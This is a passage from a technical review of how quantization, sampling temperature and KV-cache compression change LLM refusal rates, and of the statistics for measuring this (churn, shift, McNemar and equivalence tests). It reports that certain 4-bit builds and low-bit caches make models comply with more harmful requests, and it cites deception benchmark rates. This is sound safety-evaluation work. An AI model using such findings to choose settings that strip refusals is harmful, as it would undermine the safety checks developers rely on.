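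The two studies also counted changes differently. Larsen labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and counted a prompt as changed if any of its five replies received a different label. More replies and more labels both create more chances for a difference.

### Seeds and temperature

At higher temperatures, the seed affects the output by design. This table shows the percentage of prompts in Larsen's test for which the five labels were not all the same.

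| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The label "partial" accounts for some of this variation. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, labels changed on an average of 24.9% of prompts. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial replies as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

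Instability also depends on the subject of the request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 20 replies to it shared a label. By this definition, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test set with many copyright requests will therefore look less repeatable than one without them, even with the same model and settings.

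One reply per prompt is usually enough at temperature 0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label from a single reply matched the majority label from all five replies in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0, but in only 90.3% at temperature 1. With three replies at temperature 1, this rose to 94.8%. These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because the replies being checked also counted toward the majority.

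Many individual safety labels can change while the overall success rate of harmful requests changes little. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures. Its measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average success rate changed modestly. Quantization had less effect than temperature in most of the models. The success rate was no higher at 4 bits than at 16 in seven of the nine, although in SmolLM3-3B it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and high temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

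Temperature can still affect the rate, and not always in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 over five seeds. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 in models built on Llama, but models built on Mistral showed no clear effect. Larsen found the lowest compliance at temperature 1, possibly because some replies had become too incoherent to be helpful. If one team tests a baseline at temperature 0 and another tests a quantized build at 0.7, the difference between their results may not be caused by quantization.

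### The 8-bit null

Kaya tested an 8-bit build alongside each 4-bit build to see how much a very small change would move the results. This comparison is called a null because the tester expects no real effect. The 8-bit builds assigned almost exactly the same probabilities as the 16-bit models to a set of harmless replies, so by that measure they were nearly perfect copies.

The table shows results for the 562 harmful requests with a prefilled compliant opening. All the builds used MLX and greedy decoding.

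| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the baseline's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Churn at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift at 8 bits, in points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Churn at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Shift at 4 bits, in points | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Rerunning the 16-bit weights changed no replies, so the differences at 8 bits came from the change in the weights. Most replies changed at 8 bits, and about a tenth of the labels changed in two of the models. The label changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, and none of the three 8-bit shifts was statistically significant. Kaya's explanation is that a prefilled opening leaves many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. A slight change in the weights alters an early token, and the rest of the reply can then either refuse or comply.

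At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same churn, but only Qwen2.5-3B had a shift. Someone who read a few dozen changed replies from each would probably conclude that quantization had changed both models' willingness to comply. Only a comparison of rates shows that Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful replies as often as before, although to different prompts.

Kaya also measured churn under sampling at temperature 0.7. For Llama-3.2-3B, labels differed on 19.4% of prompts between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, barely more than the 18.9% between two runs of the same 16-bit model. For Qwen2.5-3B, labels differed on 18.1% of prompts between 16-bit and 4-bit runs and 15.1% between two 16-bit runs. When Kaya ran each version three times, Qwen2.5-3B's labels for the same prompt also varied more at 4 bits than at 16, which was not clearly true of Llama-3.2-3B.

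Kaya measured how much the compliance rate of Llama-3.2-3B moves under random changes as large as 4-bit rounding, which an 8-bit null cannot show. Kaya added six different sets of randomized errors of that size to the 16-bit weights and tested each version on the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts. The shifts in compliance ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and averaged −1.1. A real shift of several points in a single 4-bit build therefore does not show that 4-bit quantization generally pushes a model in that direction.

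### Calculating shift and churn

Both measures come from the same four counts. Here they are for Qwen2.5-3B's default 4-bit build in the prefilled test:

| | 4-bit reply harmful | 4-bit reply not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reply harmful | 68 | 33 |
| 16-bit reply not harmful | 68 | 393 |

The label changed from not harmful to harmful on 68 prompts, and from harmful to not harmful on 33. The other 461 prompts kept their labels.

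Shift = (68 − 33) / 562 = 35 / 562 = 6.2 percentage points.

Churn = (68 + 33) / 562 = 101 / 562 = 18.0%.

The exact McNemar test measures how easily chance could produce a split like 68 to 33. It ignores the 461 prompts whose labels didn't change and treats each of the other 101 as a coin toss, assuming quantization is equally likely to change a label in either direction. Under that assumption, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur with a probability of 0.00064, or about once in 1,600 tries. This probability is called the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

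Kaya ran this test on three models, and each additional test raises the odds of getting a significant result by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Here the corrected value is 3 × 0.00064, or about 0.0019, still well below 0.05.

The same approach works for other kinds of decision. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied it to reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chat models on the scores. In one reward model, 4-bit GPTQ changed 7.67% of decisions about which of two replies was better, but accuracy fell by only 2.78 points because 156 correct decisions became wrong and 73 wrong ones became correct. Most of these changes would not show in accuracy alone, but the McNemar test still found a clear loss.

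### When a paper gives only two rates

A reader who has only the two rates can still check them roughly by treating them as results from separate sets of prompts. The standard error of the difference is the square root of

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates and *n* is the number of prompts for each version. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. If someone repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

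Agnihotri and colleagues reported SORRY-Bench rates for Qwen3-4B of 14.67% at 16 bits and 19.00% for the INT4 build, each from 300 prompts. The difference of 4.33 points has a standard error of 3.05 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +10.3 points. The true change could be a slight improvement, no change or a substantial loss of safety. On DeceptionBench, the INT4 build's rate was 53.67%, compared with 42.67% at 16 bits, and the interval for the difference runs from about +3 to +19 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this rise, but its size is very uncertain. The 8-bit build's rate on DeceptionBench was 47.00%, and the interval for its difference from the 16-bit rate runs from about −3.6 to +12.3 points.

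This check usually overstates the uncertainty because it ignores that both versions answered the same prompts. For Kaya's 562 prompts, it gives an interval from +1.5 to +11.0 points. The paired interval, which uses the prompt-by-prompt results, is narrower, from +2.8 to +9.8.

Whether a result is significant can depend on how many labels changed in each direction, and these counts are missing. In the SORRY-Bench comparison, the INT4 build complied with 13 more requests than the 16-bit model did. If only 13 labels changed, all towards compliance, the McNemar p-value would be about 0.0002. If 33 labels changed towards compliance and 20 towards refusal, the difference would still be 13, but the p-value would be about 0.10. The two published rates fit both cases, and a paper could resolve the ambiguity by reporting the two counts.

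### "Not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

A test with few prompts can fail to detect a large effect. If a build complies with three more prompts out of 20, its compliance rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but the difference will not be statistically significant. To show that a build has not changed much, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Kadadekar cites a standard introduction to the method, a 2017 paper by Daniël Lakens.

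The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest shift small enough to ignore. Kaya chose 5 points in either direction. The researcher then calculates a 90% interval for the shift. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two versions count as equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and each allows a 5% chance of error.

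In the prefilled test, Llama-3.2-3B's default 4-bit build had a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points under the model judge, so it passed. Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand, which gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7 points. That interval shows neither a change nor equivalence. The best estimates were close, at 0.0 points from the model judge and +0.7 from the hand labels, but the hand-labelled sample was too small to rule out a large shift.

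Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with the held-out jailbreak prompts 2.5 percentage points more often than its baseline, a difference that was not significant. With 46 of 400 labels changed, the 90% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to +5.3 points. The upper end is just beyond Kaya's equivalence margin, so the test did not establish that the build was equivalent to its baseline.

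A result can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In llama.cpp's 8-bit format, Q8_0, Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.8 points less often than its baseline, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to −0.5. The p-value was 0.027 before correction for four tests and 0.11 after. The shift, if real, was probably smaller than 5 points.

A fixed margin allows a large relative increase when the baseline compliance rate is low. Without a prefilled opening, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with 9 of the 562 harmful requests (1.6%) and the default 4-bit build with 24 (4.3%). The rise of 2.7 points is significant after correction but within Kaya's margin of 5 points, which would allow the number of harmful replies to quadruple from this baseline.

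### How many prompts are enough?

The number of prompts a test needs depends on the churn as well as on the size of the shift. A common approximation for a paired test is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × churn / shift²,

with both churn and shift written as fractions. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real shift at the usual 5% significance level. With 18% churn, as in Kaya's prefilled test of Qwen2.5-3B, a test needs about 560 prompts to detect a shift of 5 points and about 3,500 to detect one of 2 points. With 10% churn, it needs about 310 and 2,000. A test with 300 prompts and 18% churn has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is about 7 points or more.

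Sampling several replies per prompt also reduces the noise, but it cannot make up for having too few prompts. Averaging five replies gives a better estimate of how often the model complies with one request, though the result still depends on which requests the researcher chose. Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts suggested a rise in compliance for 4-bit Qwen3-4B (p = 0.00018), but most of that rise disappeared on new prompts.

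## How does limited memory change what is tested?

Before a tester can measure a shift or churn, both the build and its baseline have to fit into memory. The weights need

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 7 × 16 / 8 = 14 GB, where 1 GB is a billion bytes. At 4.5 bits per weight, it needs 7 × 4.5 / 8, or about 3.9 GB. A graphics card with 12 GB, a common size for home computers, can therefore hold the 4-bit build but not the 16-bit baseline.

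| Weights | 16 bits | 8.5 bits per weight | 4.5 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.0 GB | 3.2 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 7 billion | 14.0 GB | 7.4 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 12 billion | 24.0 GB | 12.8 GB | 6.8 GB |
| 70 billion | 140.0 GB | 74.4 GB | 39.4 GB |

These figures are minimums. *Beyond Bitwidth* (2026), a study of quantized models for several languages, notes that the size of a checkpoint can differ from the memory the software allocates when loading it. The study set a limit of 5.98 GiB (about 6.4 GB) and passed a build only after a trial load. Even that measurement left out the memory a running model needs for the intermediate results of its calculations and for the key-value cache.

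### The key-value cache

A model draws on every earlier token in the conversation to produce the next one. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value contains what they take from it. Neither changes later, so the serving stack stores both in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with each token.

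Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 "heads", with 128 numbers per head, and each number normally takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A conversation of 2,048 tokens needs 0.27 GB, and 32 such conversations in parallel need 8.6 GB. That is nearly twice as much as the weights of the 4-bit build.

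| Llama-3.1-8B at 4.5 bits per weight | Weights | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation of 2,048 tokens | 4.5 GB | 0.3 GB | 4.8 GB |
| 32 conversations of 2,048 tokens | 4.5 GB | 8.6 GB | 13.1 GB |
| 16 conversations of 2,048 tokens | 4.5 GB | 4.3 GB | 8.8 GB |
| 32 conversations of 1,024 tokens | 4.5 GB | 4.3 GB | 8.8 GB |
| 32 conversations of 2,048 tokens, 8-bit cache | 4.5 GB | 4.3 GB | 8.8 GB |

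With 32 full-length conversations, even the quantized model no longer fits on a 12 GB card. The usual fixes, shown in the last three rows, are to run fewer conversations at once, shorten them, or store each number in the cache with fewer bits. All three save the same amount of memory, but some are riskier for a safety test than others.

Short tests rarely run into memory limits. A disguised request and a 128-token reply might take 500 tokens in total, so 32 such exchanges need about 2 GB. A reasoning model of the same design needs 4.3 GB for a single 32,768-token reply.

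### Small models dominate the evidence

Kaya tested models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Kadadekar tested models with up to about 7 billion, and Prosvirnin and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which proposes keeping the most safety-relevant weights at higher precision, used three models with 7 to 8 billion. All of these models fit on one 24 GB card at 16 bits.

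Limited memory is a plausible reason for these sizes, but studies do not always document it. Prosvirnin and colleagues ran a 16-bit baseline for each of their six models and mention no memory limit. *Q-realign* (2026), which proposes a way to restore a model's refusals while quantizing it, does report one. Its method needs 7.0 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, but the competing methods did not fit on small devices, so the study compared memory use on a larger server. On a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, the competing methods could handle models of only about 3 billion weights.

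A test of a model with 3 billion weights is just as valid for that model when memory is too limited to run larger ones, but its scope is narrower. Kadadekar warns against applying the study's results to models with 13 or 70 billion weights.

Renting a larger card is often cheap. Kadadekar paid $0.77 an hour for one with 48 GB, and the whole project took about 150 hours of GPU time, so running everything on the rented card would have cost about $116. A 70-billion-parameter model costs more to run because its 16-bit weights alone nearly fill three such cards. It needs four to leave room for the cache, at about $3 an hour, while its 4-bit build fits on one.

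### When the baseline does not fit

Some of Kadadekar's baselines may themselves be quantized, because a 16-bit version was not always available. The paper does not identify the models that lacked one, but it lists six builds in every GGUF format from Q6_K down to Q2_K and only four in Q8_0, so the Q8_0 file probably served as the baseline for the other two models.

Those two models are most likely Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the only ones in the study whose 16-bit weights exceed the 12 GB of memory on Kadadekar's laptop graphics card. The rented card could have held them, but the study reused earlier GGUF evaluations, which may predate the rental.

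A substitute baseline affects validity because the shift is no longer measured from the model that the developer released. The error is usually small. In the four models with both 16-bit and 8-bit versions, 8-bit quantization changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points. However, three of Kadadekar's ten hidden or near-hidden dangers passed the 10-point cutoff by less than that, and all three are builds of the two 7-billion-parameter models. If the 16-bit versions of those models refused 2.6 points less often than the 8-bit ones, none of the three would qualify. This comparison is rough because it probably mixes keyword labels with labels from a model judge.

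The tester also loses the 8-bit null, because the same build cannot be both baseline and null.

A tester without a larger card can often run the 16-bit model from the computer's main memory, though slowly. The computer reads all the weights once for each token it generates. Reading 14 GB at 50 GB per second, a typical speed for a desktop computer, takes 0.28 seconds. At that rate, 400 replies of 128 tokens take about four hours, plus the time to process the prompts. The 4-bit build takes just over one hour from main memory, so both versions can run on the same hardware. If the tester cannot run the 16-bit model even this way, the paper should call the result a shift from 8 bits.

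Some substitutions are milder. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) repeated the internal danger measurement from *Silent Alarm* on an older GPU that does not support BF16. It ran the calculations in FP16, another 16-bit format, and kept the weights at 32 bits. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, the score was 0.777 on the GPU at 32 bits and 0.796 with FP16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless prompts. That difference is close to the standard deviation of repeated runs on a CPU, which was 0.018. The substitution made little difference to this score, but the score does not measure whether the model's replies stayed the same.

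### Two machines in one study

Kadadekar ran the four smaller models on the laptop and the two 7-billion-parameter models on the rented card. Some internal measurements required holding the 16-bit model and a quantized build in memory together, which takes about 18 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Such a split makes the results harder to repeat exactly, because another team needs both types of card to get the same text. It threatens validity only if a build and its baseline run on different machines, since the measured shift then includes any effect of the hardware. Hardware probably can't explain the falls of 12 to 68 points in Kadadekar's hidden-danger builds, but it might explain a shift of 2 or 3 points.

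The remedy, which takes little extra work, is to keep each model's baseline and builds on one machine and to run one small model on both machines as a check. An hour on the rented card would probably have been enough for the check.

### The judge needs memory too

The judge model is often larger than the models it judges. Kaya's three models need 6 to 8 GB each at 16 bits, while the judge, with 14 billion weights, would need about 28 GB. Few home computers could hold the judge and a tested model in memory together at that precision.

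One solution is to generate and save all the replies first, then unload the tested model and load the judge. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) used this order. The order does not affect the labels, and saving the replies helps reproducibility because other researchers can judge them again. But it rules out tests in which the judge's score of one reply guides the next attack, unless the tester keeps swapping the two models in and out of memory.

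The other solution is to quantize the judge. Kadadekar's main judge, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, ran on the 12 GB laptop card. Its weights need 24 GB at 16 bits, and at 8 bits they would fill the card and leave no room for the cache. Kadadekar therefore almost certainly used a build of about 4 bits, unless the software kept part of the judge in main memory.

A quantized judge can fail for reasons unrelated to the replies it assesses. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the psychological safety of chatbots. About 16% of its assessments stopped partway through in the Q4_K_M format, while 99.7% were intact in Q8_0. The original model, which its developer had prepared for 4-bit use, did not have this problem at 4 bits, so the extra training seems to have made the judge more sensitive to rounding.

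Suppose a judge fails to give a complete label for 16% of replies in a test with 400 prompts, and the tester discards the incomplete labels. If the failures are independent, both versions of the model have a usable label on only about 282 prompts, or 71% (0.84 × 0.84). The validity of the result then depends on whether the discarded replies resemble the rest. If the judge fails more often on long, partly compliant replies, the tester discards more of the cases that matter most.

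Testers can guard against this by counting incomplete labels and having a higher-precision copy of the judge relabel a sample. A hosted judge needs no local memory. Kadadekar paid about $25 to have Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. But if the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the labelling.

### Shorter contexts and smaller batches

A tester can also save memory by limiting the context, the number of tokens that the prompt and reply may occupy together. This restricts the test to short exchanges. If a prompt exceeds the limit and the software cuts off the excess, the test also becomes less valid, because the model may not receive the system prompt or the story that disguises a request. A judge's prompt can be cut off in the same way. The prompt for *aipsy-judge* has about 5,000 tokens, and its developers rejected a shorter limit in training because it would have removed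 the scoring instructions.

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) does not concern safety, but it shows how to handle a short context. Khaybullina tested how six 8-bit builds respond to invented earnings reports, using a context of only 512 tokens, and checked that every prompt and answer fitted into it.

Partway through the run for Qwen2.5-7B, Khaybullina had to replace the computing environment and cut the batch size from 512 to 128 to save memory. In llama.cpp, batch size is the number of prompt tokens the program processes at once, not the number of prompts. Because batch size can affect the output, Khaybullina recomputed twelve saved cases under the new setting before continuing, to confirm that the results still held.

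Twelve cases were a reasonable check in that study because it compared exact probabilities, where even a small numerical change would show. In a safety test that compares only labels, twelve matches are much weaker evidence. If the new setting changed 22% of labels, twelve randomly chosen cases would still all match about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 300 matching cases. Rerunning the whole test under the new setting is safer if time allows.

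### A compressed cache can change refusals

Storing the cache in fewer bits saves memory without changing the weights, but it can weaken refusals. Xu and colleagues quantized only the cache of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits. They tested the models on five benchmarks with 1,894 prompts in total, using greedy decoding and replies of up to 256 tokens. WildGuard, a 7-billion-weight model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, labelled the replies.

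Their main measure is the share of the baseline's refusals that turn into compliance. It leaves out changes from compliance to refusal, so it measures neither shift nor churn. This matters little with AdvBench, because a baseline that refuses nearly everything has few compliant replies that could become refusals.

For each model, the table shows results on 520 AdvBench prompts at the precision where Xu and colleagues tested a repair. Some repairs keep certain layers of the cache at 16 bits, and the others use a separate scale for each group of 64 numbers.

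| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | Groups of 64 | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | Groups of 64 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% |
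| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | Groups of 64 | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | Groups of 64 | 2.5% |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B call for some caution. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. A model this degraded probably writes nonsense, which a judge looking for refusals may count as compliance. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so a routine quality check would have missed that it lost about one refusal in seven.

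Larger models withstood more compression but were still affected by it. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B lost some. At 2 bits, even Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals.

The cause resembles that of unusually large weights, because a few positions in the keys and values hold much larger numbers than the rest. If refusal depends on the small numbers, quantizing in smaller groups protects it. Xu and colleagues test for this by giving each position its own scale in the most sensitive layer and counting how many refusals return. The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. Most repairs use about 3 to 7% more cache memory, but the one for Phi-3.5-mini uses 47% more, which cancels much of the memory saving.

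Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache, but Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM's built-in 8-bit formats on Qwen2.5-7B. E5M2 turned 30.3% of refusals into compliance and E4M3 turned 7.1%, while simulated 8-bit storage with equally spaced levels turned only 0.2%. Both vLLM formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves E4M3 only eight levels between any number and its double, and E5M2 only four. The label "8-bit cache", like "4-bit model", therefore doesn't fully specify what was tested.

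The cache format is a setting of the serving stack, so testers can't tell it from the name of the model file. Suppose a tester can fit the 16-bit baseline on a card only by compressing its cache, but runs the 4-bit build with a normal one. The baseline may then refuse less often than the original model does, which could hide a real loss of refusals in the 4-bit build, and repeating the test would give the same wrong result. The safest course is to keep the cache at 16 bits for both versions and process fewer conversations at once. A tester who wants to know how a compressed cache behaves in everyday use should test it separately, with the same weights in both runs.

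## Does it matter who made the quantized file, and how?

Kadadekar and Kaya used different settings to make 4-bit AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, and only Kadadekar's build refused far less often than its baseline. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) gives Kadadekar's settings, but it comes from the project behind those builds and has had no outside peer review.

| | Kadadekar's AWQ build | Kaya's AWQ build |
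|---|---|---|
| Tool | AutoAWQ 0.2.9 | mlx-lm 0.32.2 |
| Group size | 128 | 64 |
| Calibration text | WikiText-2 | mlx-lm's default text |
| Calibration samples | 128 | 128, each of 512 tokens |
| Software that ran the build | Transformers | MLX |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the conflicting results, as could the different prompts and judges.

### From checkpoint to download

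A build starts with a checkpoint, which its maker usually downloads from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. Developers sometimes change the files after release, so two people who download the same model a month apart may get different files. Each change creates a new revision with its own identifier. A maker can also start from a copy that somebody else has modified.

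The source can also vary in precision. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16, which has finer steps. Converting BF16 weights to FP16 leaves most of them unchanged, but the very smallest lose digits or become zero. Some makers start from an 8-bit file because it is smaller. This rounds each weight twice, first to 8 bits and then to 4, so a weight almost halfway between two 4-bit levels can end up on the wrong one.

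The maker then chooses a tool and a group size. The tool's version matters because developers fix bugs and change default settings. A different group size changes nearly every rounding error. Banterhearts lists the AWQ and GPTQ builds at about 4.0 bits per weight, which leaves out the scales and offsets. If each group of 128 has a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset, as is usual in these formats, the figure is

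(128 × 4 + 16 + 4) / 128 = 532 / 128 ≈ 4.16 bits per weight.

Kaya's AWQ build uses 4.50 because its groups are half as large and its offsets take 16 bits.

Tools also differ in which parts of the model they round. MLX's default setting rounds all 253 weight matrices of Qwen2.5-3B and leaves only some small sets of numbers, such as the biases, at 16 bits. Its "mixed 4/6" recipe stores two kinds of matrix at 6 bits in about half of the layers. Prosvirnin and colleagues used a variant of NF4 with "double quantization", which compresses the scales as well as the weights.

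AWQ and GPTQ builds also depend on the calibration text. Kadadekar used WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that cont
 few harmful requests and no chatbot refusals. Banterhearts lists the use of a single calibration set as a limitation and proposes trying chat data or examples of refusals. Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya made two builds that differed only in calibration text, so their results cannot show how much the text affects refusals.

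Calibration can also affect GGUF files, because llama.cpp can use an importance matrix, a file that records which weights matter most on a sample text. Kaya made the Q4_K_M builds without one, but many people who upload GGUF files use one. Their Q4_K_M files therefore contain different rounding errors from Kaya's, even when the source model and format name are the same.

### Testing real and artificial rounding errors

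These differences matter for safety only if refusals depend on the exact pattern of the rounding errors, and perhaps they don't. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights, and any change of that size might push a given model in the same direction. Every 4-bit build of the model would then shift in roughly the same way, whoever made it.

Kaya tested this by making 16-bit models with artificial rounding errors. If *W* stands for the original weights, the real error is

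*E* = (weights restored from the 4-bit build) − *W*.

In the first section's example with eight invented weights, *E* is the last column of the table. The next table shows these errors and three of the changes Kaya made to them.

| Original weight | Real error | Mirrored | One possible shuffle | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.000 |
| −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.010 |
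| −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.005 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| 0.09 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.005 |
| 0.21 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.005 |
| 0.33 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.010 |
| 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.000 |

The mirrored version, *W* − *E*, moves every weight as far as rounding does, but in the opposite direction. The shuffled versions reassign the errors among the weights within each group of 64. Kaya also made Gaussian versions, replacing the errors with random numbers from a bell curve and rescaling them so that each row of a matrix changed by the same total amount as under real rounding. The scaled versions, *W* + *aE*, use half (*a* = ½) or twice (*a* = 2) the real error.

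Kaya first checked that the method worked. A 16-bit model with weights *W* + *E* should behave like the real 4-bit build, apart from small differences in calculation. On 200 prompts, the 16-bit copy chose the same first token as the real build 100% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 99.5% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. But on the first 150 safety prompts, the Qwen copy shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build. When Kaya reran the test on all 562 prompts, the shifts were closer, at 4.8 points for the copy and 6.2 for the real build.

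The main experiment covered the two cases where the default 4-bit build's compliance had shifted. These were Qwen2.5-3B with a prefilled compliant opening and Llama-3.2-3B on the held-out jailbreak prompts. The table shows the change in compliance from the 16-bit baseline, in percentage points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| *W* + *E* at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
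| Mirrored, *W* − *E* | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half error, *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double error, *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions shifted Qwen2.5-3B by an average of only +0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1. The real build's shift was 5.8 points above that average for Qwen (95% interval 3.0 to 8.7) and 9.1 points below it for Llama (5.9 to 12.3). If the models responded this way to any change of that size, the random versions would have shifted them the same way as the real build.

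The mirrored versions support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Both shifts changed sign, but neither was significant on its own. Half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts estimates the part of the effect that reverses with the error, which for Llama is (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points. Half their sum estimates the part that does not reverse, (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points. About a third of Llama's drop in compliance may therefore be a response to changed weights in general. Its shuffled versions also averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, but its Gaussian versions averaged +2.5.

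The effect grows with the error in the scaled versions. From the mirrored version (*a* = −1) to the doubled one (*a* = 2), compliance rose by about 4.6 points per unit of *a* in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by about 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. The results for the doubled errors are harder to interpret because those errors did much more general damage.

Kaya reports lost capability in nats per token. A loss of *x* nats multiplies the typical probability of each token in the 16-bit model's harmless replies by *e*^−*x*. With the half-size error, Llama lost 0.005 nats, which lowers that probability by about 0.5%. Few routine quality checks would detect this loss, but the model's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

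### Same number of bits, different result

The artificial versions are useful for finding a cause, but nobody distributes them. Kaya also tested several real 4-bit formats on Qwen2.5-3B, again with the prefilled opening.

| Build of Qwen2.5-3B | Bits per weight | Shift in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| MLX, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 |
| MLX, mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | +8.0 |
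| MLX default, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 |
| MLX's AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 |

File size was a poor guide to how much a build changed the rate of harmful replies. MXFP4 uses the fewest bits but barely changed the rate, while the mixed recipe uses more bits than the default and had a larger shift. The four MLX builds other than AWQ differed from one another by more than chance would easily explain (corrected p = 0.000048).

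The two builds with 5.00 bits per weight are the closest comparison. The MLX build shifted towards harmful replies, while Q4_K_M changed the labels of 15.8% of prompts with almost no net shift. The 16-bit baselines in the two programs did not differ significantly. The gap between the builds is 5.3 points, which is slightly more than two standard errors if both estimates are about as uncertain as Kaya's other results. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one.

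Kaya found no way to predict a shift from the errors without running a safety test. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift even though its errors hardly resembled the default build's (median cosine similarity 0.04). The comparison of errors is imperfect because AWQ rescales parts of the model before rounding. In Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ did not reproduce the default build's shift.

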